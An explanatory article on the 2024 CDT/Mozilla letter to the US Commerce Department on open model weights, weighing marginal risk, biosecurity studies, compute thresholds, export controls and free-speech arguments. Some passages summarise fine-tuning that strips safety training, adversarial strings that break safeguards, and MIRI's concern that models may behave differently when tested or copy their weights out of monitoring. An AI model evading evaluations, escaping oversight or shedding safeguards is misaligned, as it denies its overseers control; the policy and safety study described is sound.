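# The 2024 civil-society letter to the US Commerce Department on open AI model weights

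## The letter, its signers and the inquiry it answered

On 25 March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, about artificial intelligence models that anyone can download. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, drafted the letter, titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signers argued that such models significantly benefit the public, asked the government to judge them by evidence of the additional harm they cause, and warned against broad restrictions such as export controls. Raimondo's department was then collecting public comments for a report to President Joe Biden on these models.

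### What publishing the weights does

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Anyone who has the finished weights can skip training, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) explained when it opened the inquiry. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so users can reach that closed model only through a website or a programming interface. Meta posted Llama 2's weights for download, which made it an open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models can still withhold the training data or the code, and many attach licences that forbid certain uses, so "open" often means less here than it does in open-source software.

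Once a model's weights are public, users can train it further on their own data, or fine-tune it, to suit a particular job or language. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Caleb Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a defence and security think tank, judged this relatively easy and cheap in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off an account. The developer of an open model can do none of this with copies on other people's computers, and it cannot recall them if someone later discovers a dangerous capability.

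People who run a model on their own machine need no internet connection, and their data never has to leave the device. Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), in longer comments that it sent two days after the joint letter, gave the example of Mistral 7B, which is small enough for a laptop or even a phone. But Withers noted that the largest models are impractical to run on consumer hardware.

### The inquiry, and the agency behind it

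Biden began the inquiry on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order is now defunct, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy. Section 4.6, printed in full in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Biden cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards.

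NTIA, the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, opened the consultation on 21 February 2024, and its official notice set a deadline of 27 March. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists nine groups of questions for the public, including how the risks of public weights compare with those of private ones, how far the lessons of open-source software apply, and whether the amount of computation used in training is a useful measure of danger. NTIA was therefore already asking about the comparison with closed models that the signers urged on Raimondo. The agency received 362 comments, according to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

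NTIA could only advise. The signers probably wrote to Raimondo because another of the secretary's agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), could act. BIS runs export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Posting a file on a public website makes it available worldwide at once, so a control that covered open weights would in practice come close to a ban on publishing them.

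The signers had some grounds for thinking that BIS might propose controls on models. In a footnote they quoted its head, Alan Estevez, from a public event in December 2023, recorded in *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Estevez said of large language models that "we're having those discussions" and that a team was working on the answer. The signers also cited an October 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, in which Karen Hao reported that Commerce was considering a blockade on general-purpose AI programs. If BIS did propose controls on models, they wanted a public comment period on those too.

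Estevez later explained his reasons more fully in a conversation at the think tank CSIS, saying that the next generations of models would help with cyber warfare and biological development. The signers had read the bureau's interest correctly, but BIS directed the kind of restrictions they feared for open models at closed ones. In May 2024, Commerce was reportedly considering limits on exports of proprietary models (Taipei Times, 2024). In June 2026, BIS ordered the closed-model developer Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

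### Who signed

The organisations that signed ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They also included digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, the Federation of American Scientists, Creative Commons and Library Futures. Among the academics were the security writer Bruce Schneier at Harvard, the legal scholar Mark Lemley at Stanford and the computer scientist Dawn Song at Berkeley. In the announcement by Mozilla (2024), Kevin Bankston, CDT's adviser on AI governance, cited this range as a sign of how many communities care about open AI. It is a sign of that interest, but it is weaker evidence that the signers were right, partly because several of them had a stake in the outcome.

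Two of the organisations, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, build open models, and NTIA named both as developers in its request for comment. Chamber of Progress is a trade group. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) lists Amazon, Google and Facebook among its first backers, which help fund it but have no vote on its policies. Joelle Pineau signed as a professor at McGill University. She was also Meta's vice president for AI research at the time, but the signature page does not mention Meta. Fortune (2025) called her the face of the company's "open-source" approach. Mozilla Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that Mozilla has a subsidiary that works on open-source AI and that Mozilla earns royalties from the search engines built into Firefox.

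Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA and therefore the inquiry, once worked at CDT, as did Deirdre Mulligan, a White House technology official who also received a copy of the letter. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) shows both among former staff in a 1997 photograph.

The signers' interests don't make their arguments wrong, and companies on the other side had interests too. Mozilla accused the closed developers of citing misuse as cover for stifling competition. But the term "civil society" fits the list only loosely, since it includes a trade group and an executive of the company with the most prominent open models in the country, who is listed under a university's name.

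### What the signers asked for

The signers agreed on three points. First, they said open models can significantly benefit society, and policy should sustain and expand those benefits. Second, they asked that policy rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. They wanted better measures of that risk than the computing power used in training. Third, they asked the government to address any well-defined marginal risk with tailored remedies. They thought enforcing civil-rights law or the law on unfair trade against particular harms would work better than broad limits on weights, which they considered harmful, perhaps impractical and perhaps unconstitutional.

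In the last of these points, the signers wrote, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial," and conceded that in some situations it may make the risks from AI worse. They did not name the situations, which is a real gap because a reader in government would want to know which cases even supporters of openness consider dangerous. Signers also gave the concession different weight in public. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024) quotes it in full. Open Technology Institute's *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics* (2024) acknowledges that open models carry risks, "just like closed models". Bankston told the press that the benefits were "rather clear" and the added risks were not.

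The letter warns about export controls and closes with three requests. The signers wanted more federal money for research into open approaches, and they wanted officials to work with open-source developers on better standards for testing and releasing models. They also asked that NTIA's report, and any decision on export controls, go through a review that included the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as those for national security. They accordingly sent copies of the letter to the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Science Foundation, among others.

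### Do open models bring the benefits the signers claimed?

The signers first supported their claim of public benefit by citing open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. They valued it at more than $8 trillion and wrote that it is part of 96% of commercial software. The 96% figure comes from the software company Synopsys, which examined 1,067 commercial codebases in 2023 and counted those containing any open source, so a program with one small open-source component counts the same as one made almost wholly of such components. The $8 trillion is an estimate by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues at Harvard Business School of what it would cost firms to replace open source if it did not exist. According to CDT's summary of the same study, firms would then have to spend 3.5 times as much on software. Neither the 96% nor the $8 trillion figure concerns model weights, and CDT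 admitted in its comments that the history of open source "is not a promise" about AI.

The signers also cited examples from AI itself: AlexNet, an influential design for image recognition; the programming toolkits PyTorch and TensorFlow; and published research on attention, the mechanism central to today's language models. Open science clearly helped the AI industry develop. But a developer can publish designs, tools and papers while keeping the weights private, so these examples support open research more directly than they support open weights.

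The analogy with software is weakest on security. Programmers expect that when many people read code, someone will find and fix its flaws, but nobody can read weights that way. CDT acknowledged this and added that a developer who fixes a fault in an open model cannot make everyone adopt the fix. A malicious user may well prefer the old version, because the ability the developer wants to suppress may be the one the user wants. Withers argued that opening ordinary software protects its users from flaws in the code, whereas much of the danger in a powerful model comes from the person using it.

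Model weights are useful even when people can't read them, because researchers can experiment on them. An auditor of a closed model sees only its inputs and outputs, but one who has the weights can also trace what happens inside the model, retrain it and mount stronger attacks on it. CDT gave the example of Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who tested language models for prejudice against African American English. They found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant who spoke in that dialect, but they could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because it was closed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, working partly with open models, found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which matters to closed developers who sell fine-tuning as a service.

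This is the best-supported part of the signers' case, but it proves less than they needed. Publishing Llama's weights doesn't let auditors examine GPT-4, and a company could give auditors access privately without publishing its weights. Another of CDT's examples, the discovery of child sexual abuse material in the LAION image collection, depended on open training data, which many open-weight developers do not provide.

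Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to devise strings of text that break a model's safeguards, then found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. CDT counted this as a benefit of open models, since they had helped to expose weaknesses in closed ones, but NTIA cited the same paper under risks because the work had also helped people to attack closed models. Both readings are fair, and which matters more depends on whether developers can repair the weakness faster than others exploit it.

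CDT supported its case on competition with figures. Meta reported over 100 million downloads of its Llama models by December 2023, and academic teams had turned Llama into capable chatbots for about $100 (Koala), about $300 (Vicuna) and under $600 (Alpaca). Firms that build on closed models told CDT's researchers that sudden changes to the models or the terms of service made it hard to maintain stable products. Customers who fine-tune a model through one provider's interface also often cannot take the result elsewhere. Open weights ease that dependence. They also let researchers adapt Llama to Southeast Asian languages that the big developers had served poorly.

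The cheap chatbots, however, cost so little because Meta had already paid to train the underlying model. Vicuna's developers also drew on OpenAI's work by training it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The figures are therefore evidence of competition among developers who build on large models, but not of competition to make those models. CDT itself attributed the tendency towards concentration among model makers to the high cost of computing power, which publishing weights does not lower. Publishing weights also does not provide the training data, and Withers observed that users without it remain at a disadvantage to the developer. CDT acknowledged the precedent of Google, which gave away a mobile operating system and a browser and became more powerful.

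The supply of open models therefore depends on a few organisations that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. Mistral, the French start-up behind the laptop-sized model, had released the weights of its earlier flagships. In early 2024 it withheld the weights of Mistral Large and offered the model only through online interfaces, including a partnership with Microsoft. No regulator had required this. The letter comes closest to addressing that dependence in the half-sentence where the signers ask for public research money.

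## Marginal risk as the test for policy

The signers wanted officials to consider only the risk that an open model adds. They took this test from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which was published a month before the letter. They cited it as "recent research", but eight of the letter's 24 academic signers are among the paper's 25 authors, and so is Kevin Bankston, the letter's contact at CDT.

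### What counts as marginal

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The total risk is the expected harm once a model's weights are public, and the marginal risk is that total minus the harm expected without their release. In a hypothetical case, fraudsters would cheat 1,000 people a year without a certain model's release and 1,030 with it. An official who looked only at the total might ban the model expecting to help all 1,030 people, when keeping the weights private would spare only 30.

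The same model will look more or less dangerous depending on whether R₀ is the risk from a search engine, from a closed model with filters, or from the open models that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones, such as releasing the same model only through an online interface. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users often get round their safeguards. An open model adds less risk when the safeguards on its closed equivalent are easier to bypass.

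The definition covers only deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues exclude scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control, calling them speculative. These scenarios are the main concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI. MIRI (2024) raised them in its own comments to NTIA, two days after the letter. Passing the marginal-risk test would not address this concern.

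### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their procedure from how computer-security specialists analyse threats. One of their two worked cases concerns sexual images fabricated without the consent of the people depicted.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
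2. **Establish the existing risk.** People have long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot, which ran on older techniques, made more than 100,000.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users have adapted open image models to depict particular people, and non-experts find these much easier to use than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce limits that users of open models easily avoid.
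5. **Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. The authorities can still act against models that someone has tailored to this purpose, and against people who distribute the images.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards on future models would not stop people misusing the old ones, and some images will circulate on encrypted or anonymous services.

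Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences are hard to find. The marginal risk test can therefore count against open models even when supporters of openness apply it.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, as of February 2024, in their other case, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same models with better access to their own systems. The judgment assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, so anyone relying on it now would have to check that assumption again.

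*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Hazell had shown in 2023 that language models could write personalised scam emails, but gave little analysis of how well email services' protections would stop them. Seger and colleagues described AI-written malware but gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. Gopal and colleagues, who studied pandemic pathogens, did not compare a model's help with the information already available online.

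Only Thiel and colleagues' study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. This was evidence that open models had added to the problem.

The score of six out of seven is easy to overinterpret, because Kapoor and colleagues picked a single study for each misuse and did not require it to compare open models with anything. They also say that an incomplete study may still be right. They established that researchers had mostly not measured the marginal risk by early 2024, not that the risk was small. They add that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

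### Disinformation

*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* uses disinformation as its example. The signers wrote that anyone who says open models make disinformation campaigns easier must compare those models with closed image models, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and with older tools like Photoshop. A footnote quotes two signers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that the cost of making false content is not what holds these campaigns back.

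A propagandist has to produce content, run convincing fake accounts, get past the platforms' moderators and persuade people. If pictures are already cheap, making them cheaper barely helps. Kapoor and colleagues made the same point about a 2023 study in which Musser calculated how much language models cut the cost of writing propaganda. They noted that Musser left out the cost of distributing it, which they thought was probably much larger.

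This is plausible, but the signers gave no figures for it, and their comparison with DALL-E 3 leaves out that OpenAI can refuse a request for a fake picture of a candidate or ban the user. How much this matters depends on how often refusals and bans work. Musser had at least examined that question by looking at what it costs to avoid monitoring.

The comparison with Photoshop also gives different results for different kinds of fake image. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add a good deal to what people could already do with Photoshop when making sexual images. This is probably because one such image is enough to harm its victim, so the skill needed to make it was a real barrier. A fake image of a politician, by contrast, usually achieves little unless someone can also get it in front of voters.

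### Biological weapons

A single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and evidence on marginal risk is harder to collect here. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an early experiment on whether a language model helps a would-be attacker more than the internet alone does. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three play the attackers. They wrote four scenarios, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. Three more teams, with narrower experience, worked on one of the scenarios with a model. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

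Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). Mouton and colleagues combined the scores as a geometric mean, √(B × O), because an attack needs both kinds of feasibility. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between biological attack plans written with a model and those written without one. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally matched what anyone could find online. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

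However, only four teams in RAND's experiment worked without a model, and the researchers thought that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to one. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also did not measure how far the models fell short. Because the teams had only made plans, Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had perhaps overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

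The RAND experiment also compared models with the internet, not open models with closed ones, so it cannot show how much of the danger comes from openness once models add something to a web search. If no model adds anything, publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger.

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* still held that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with such weapons than public sources did. In July 2025, OpenAI was more cautious about its own closed model ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI uses that label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

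OpenAI was then preparing to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the High level, and with open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

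In biology, the modified model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

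This study comes closer than the RAND study to what the signers asked for. Wallace and colleagues compared an open model directly with its alternatives before release, after modifying it as an attacker might. They did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But a company was judging its own product, and it used question sets, which are an indirect guide to what a person could do in a laboratory. The result dates from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, so their finding should not be applied to the open models of late 2026.

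### Objections to the test

Wallace and colleagues found a small marginal risk but warned about relying on that measure. A series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear step up. If ten releases each scored three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, the total increase would be thirty points, yet each release would pass as a small change. The baseline also shifts as closed models become more dangerous, so an open model of equal ability adds less marginal risk even as the total risk rises.

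The usual reply is right that blocking a single release does little good when people can already download another model that is just as capable. The reply is stronger because the open models that Wallace and colleagues used for comparison came from Chinese developers, whom the US government cannot order to stop. But officials who write a rule are deciding about a whole series of releases. They could measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of a given year, which the framework permits. They could also limit absolute risk, which Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider as well. NTIA, too, warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more. The objection is a good reason not to use marginal risk as the only test, but it is still useful as one of two tests.

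Evidence also tends to come late, because most researchers study models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged that this research provides relatively little information about the next release. Proof that a model has a dangerous ability might come only after someone has published the model and nobody can take it back. MIRI went further and argued that developers cannot reliably rule out an ability even after training, because users may later find prompts or fine-tuning methods that bring it out.

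Officials can get some evidence earlier by watching the leading closed models, since NTIA expected open models to gain similar abilities within months or years. Developers can also run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, but this depends on their willingness and skill. Wallace and colleagues concede that better data or tools might have drawn stronger abilities out of the model. Early testing is therefore reasonable for dangers that someone has thought to test for, but poorly suited to the unexpected abilities that concerned MIRI.

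The hardest disagreement is over the burden of proof. By asking for "clear evidence" of marginal risk, the signers put the burden on those who want restrictions. MIRI wanted it on developers, who should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will cause no significant harm. In March 2024 the two sides might have reached the same verdict on most models, because MIRI thought the systems of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and counted their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. The two sides would disagree about a much stronger model whose risks nobody had measured.

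The signers could answer that restrictions also harm research and competition, among other things, and that no developer can prove a model harmless. MIRI itself says that nobody can currently establish the true limits of a model's abilities, so MIRI's standard, if applied strictly, would probably stop every release of a powerful model. MIRI responds that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who never agreed to them.

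Kapoor and colleagues lean towards the signers' position. They advise policymakers to consider intervening once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. Waiting for that research makes sense for scam emails, where delay does limited damage and officials can correct course, but much less sense for an engineered pandemic. The definition of marginal risk does not require the same standard of proof for both, because an official can act on a small chance that R₁ − R₀ is enormous. The signers demand clear evidence without distinguishing between the two kinds of risk.

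### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Measuring what a model can do is slow and contested, so regulators have often counted the operations needed to train it instead. Biden's executive order used a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. The signers wanted better measures. They quoted Rishi Bommasani, who had written that nobody had shown that training compute predicts a model's results on tests of risk, let alone its effects on society.

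MIRI instead thought compute was adequate at the time for deciding which developers should share safety information, but expected the measure to fail because the compute needed to train an equally powerful model halves about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2^(33/8), or about 17, in the 33 months to December 2026. A cutoff of 10²⁶ would have to drop to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ to cover models of the same ability. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower the cutoff quickly, and to base it on forecasts, until someone found a principled way to measure dangerous abilities directly.

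NTIA saw a similar problem with the order's minimum number of parameters, which NTIA took to be 10 billion. It pointed out that better designs and training methods can let smaller models match the performance of models that once needed more parameters.

MIRI's forecast has held up well. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models include some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers all stages of training and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the very largest models could still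 exceed the cutoff, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, the order's cutoff would have missed most of the models that a leading developer released that year, and open models that trail them could well fall below it too.

AI companies have since discussed a possible replacement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. This is a serious gap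 for open models, because anyone with the weights can continue training them. Wallace and colleagues made gpt-oss more capable in biology entirely after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have caught the change.

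## The case for controls and the case against them

Safety advocates wanted officials to act before anyone published a dangerous model, which meant acting without the clear evidence that the signers demanded. The advocates disagreed about how far the government should go.

### What the advocates asked for

Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, proposed the strictest controls. In a March 2024 action plan that the State Department commissioned but did not endorse, it urged the government to consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that officials keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. MIRI wanted weights released only with confidence that no significant harm would follow, a standard short of a ban. It also wanted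 regulators who could audit developers and stop releases that were against the public interest.

The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, had asked governments that spring for mandatory outside audits and for measures to prevent and trace model leaks. Anthony Barrett, a risk specialist affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, favoured staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later if the risks look acceptable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, made the mildest request. It wanted the government to prepare export controls but not impose them yet.

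Several of these proposals were narrower than the "broad export controls" that the signers attacked, and staged release was hardly in dispute. CDT (2024) called the range of options between fully closed and fully open "particularly promising" to study. Its examples included letting researchers test a model before publication and holding back models with especially risky abilities until they had been tested further. CDT meant these as good practice but was much warier of the government requiring them.

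### The argument from irreversibility

MIRI set out the advocates' shared reasoning in the most detail. Its first premise is that nobody can undo a release. MIRI looked at two possible remedies, both in early research: building a model that runs only on particular chips, and training a "self-destructing" model that resists fine-tuning for specified harmful tasks. Developers must add either protection before release, and the second does nothing about a dangerous ability the model already has.

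The second premise is that users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. The closed developers Anthropic and OpenAI had rules promising stronger protections for more capable models, including monitoring and tighter security around the weights. MIRI argued that a model that needed such protections to be safe would lose them if its weights were published.

MIRI's third premise was that tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities, but it thought testers could gain some confidence about deliberate misuse if they tried to carry out dangerous tasks with the model's help, using every available enhancement, and failed. It was much less confident about tests of what a model might do on its own, such as copying its weights to somewhere its developers could not monitor. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and MIRI cited an early sign of this in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic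 had just released.

The advocates concluded from these premises that developers should show a model is safe before they publish it. The first two premises are solid, and CDT accepted the substance of both. But the conclusion also depends on how bad the possible harm is, since few people would make scientists prove every paper harmless even though published papers can't be recalled either.

The strongest point in the argument for waiting is that a developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Waiting hinders outside safety researchers, however, which is why MIRI saw a case for opening up the weaker models of the time.

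For stronger models, MIRI proposed structured access, in which chosen researchers would get limited use of a model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights. It suggested that the government fund this, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools. It also wanted incentives for developers to take part.

Structured access answers much of the signers' argument about audits, but it does little for a start-up that wants to build on a model or a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines. Its value for audits also depends on who chooses the researchers. CDT noted that technology platforms, including AI developers, had prevented research that could reveal harms. A developer that controls access could exclude its critics, so a public body would probably have to run the scheme or set its terms.

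### Would restrictions cost too much, or fail?

A footnote in *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* lists three likely harms of broad restrictions. The restrictions could slow American innovation, much as the signers said export controls on encryption in early web browsers had held back online commerce. They could also hinder safety testing, which often relies on open models. And a licensing system could burden small firms most, because they have fewer resources to deal with it.

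The signers did not estimate these harms, which depend heavily on the rule. A control on all open weights would harm the start-ups and universities that build on them. A control on only the most capable new models would let those users keep everything already published, and few small firms could afford to train a model it covered. The Johns Hopkins proposal would do little harm unless officials activated the controls.

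The signers argued that restrictions might be impractical, citing a February 2020 paper by Carrick Flynn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Flynn advised against export controls on general-purpose AI software and predicted that they would probably fail. The paper predates ChatGPT and the widespread use of large language models outside the field, so it is weak support for a claim about 2024.

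CDT had better evidence, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Among the open models with more than 35 billion parameters, it found Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek from China, Falcon from the United Arab Emirates and Mixtral from France. The only American model was Llama 2. CDT inferred that restricting American exports would slow open development somewhat but might also help foreign developers dominate it. It admitted that the government might hold classified information that pointed the other way.

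This is a strong objection to controls meant to keep ordinary open models from China, which already makes its own. It is weaker against a rule that stops an American company from publishing a model well ahead of every foreign one, because no substitute exists yet. Even that rule would provide only temporary safety. How much delay would justify the rule's drawbacks depends on what others do in the meantime, such as whether companies that make synthetic DNA start screening their customers.

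MIRI pointed out that the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked, and that Mistral had reported a leak after an anonymous user posted a link to a model on the message board 4chan. MIRI cited these leaks as evidence that powerful models tend to spread. They also show that a ban on publication would achieve little unless developers could protect the weights from theft.

### Enforcing the laws that already exist

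The signers proposed enforcing existing law against particular harms instead. This makes good sense in discrimination cases. CDT explained that the fairness of an AI system depends on how people use it, and that algorithms that look fair separately can combine into an unfair system, and vice versa. A regulator who inspected only the weights could therefore miss discrimination in a landlord's or lender's actual decisions. Regulators can apply the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to those decisions whether the model is open or closed. CDT added that the government could prosecute companies that market models deceptively or for illegal purposes.

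The approach works against a landlord or bank because they can be found and have something to lose. It works poorly against an anonymous attacker, and punishment after the fact can't undo a pandemic. The signers partly met this objection by citing Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended acting at later "choke points", such as the purchase of biological sequences. Screening those purchases would help against attackers whichever model they used, if any. But it protects only against attacks that pass through a known choke point, and some serious dangers may not have one. MIRI's main worry, an AI system acting outside human control, might not involve a suspicious buyer.

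### The encryption cases

The constitutional argument begins with two cases from the 1990s, when the US government put strong encryption software on its export-control lists. Posting such software online counted as exporting it, so its authors needed a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission for either. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which later signed the letter to Raimondo. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The majority held that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code, the text that programmers write and read, much as mathematicians do in equations, so the First Amendment's protection of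 speech applied. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts seldom allow. The majority took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew this opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department settled before they could rule. Bernstein could publish, but the opinion has no legal force. The signers noted the withdrawal in their citation, but a reader who didn't know legal abbreviations could easily have missed it.

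*Junger v. Daley* is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on a website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It chose intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than the Ninth Circuit's, because the government was regulating what the code did. Under this test officials must still show that the harm is real and that their rule will reduce it.

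CDT told NTIA that the government had failed that test in *Junger*. But according to a later appeals ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to a lower court without deciding whether the regulations could stand. *Junger* is therefore good authority that source code can be speech, but the court did not strike down an export control. In 2001, the Second Circuit treated software for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it. Courts might likewise uphold a restriction on weights even if they accept that weights are speech.

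### Are weights speech?

CDT conceded that weights are not code. It compared them to a very complex database that only a machine can read, and acknowledged that this might matter, because the earlier courts had stressed that programmers could read source code. But it argued that weights might be more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect a vast amount of human language or imagery and a user who runs them receives text or pictures. Courts have long recognised a right to receive information as well as to express it. CDT cited an article on this right by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and two of the letter's signers, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson.

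If courts accepted this reasoning, a rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights would be a prior restraint, and CDT thought it would almost certainly fail without strong safeguards. CDT saw less constitutional risk in requiring developers to disclose facts about a model, and less still in regulating particular uses, such as hiring.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who generally supports open models, answered the letter ten days after it appeared. He argued that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly control what a machine does. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the short program that defines a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing by reading the list of numbers that training produces. He therefore likened weights to object code for First Amendment purposes.

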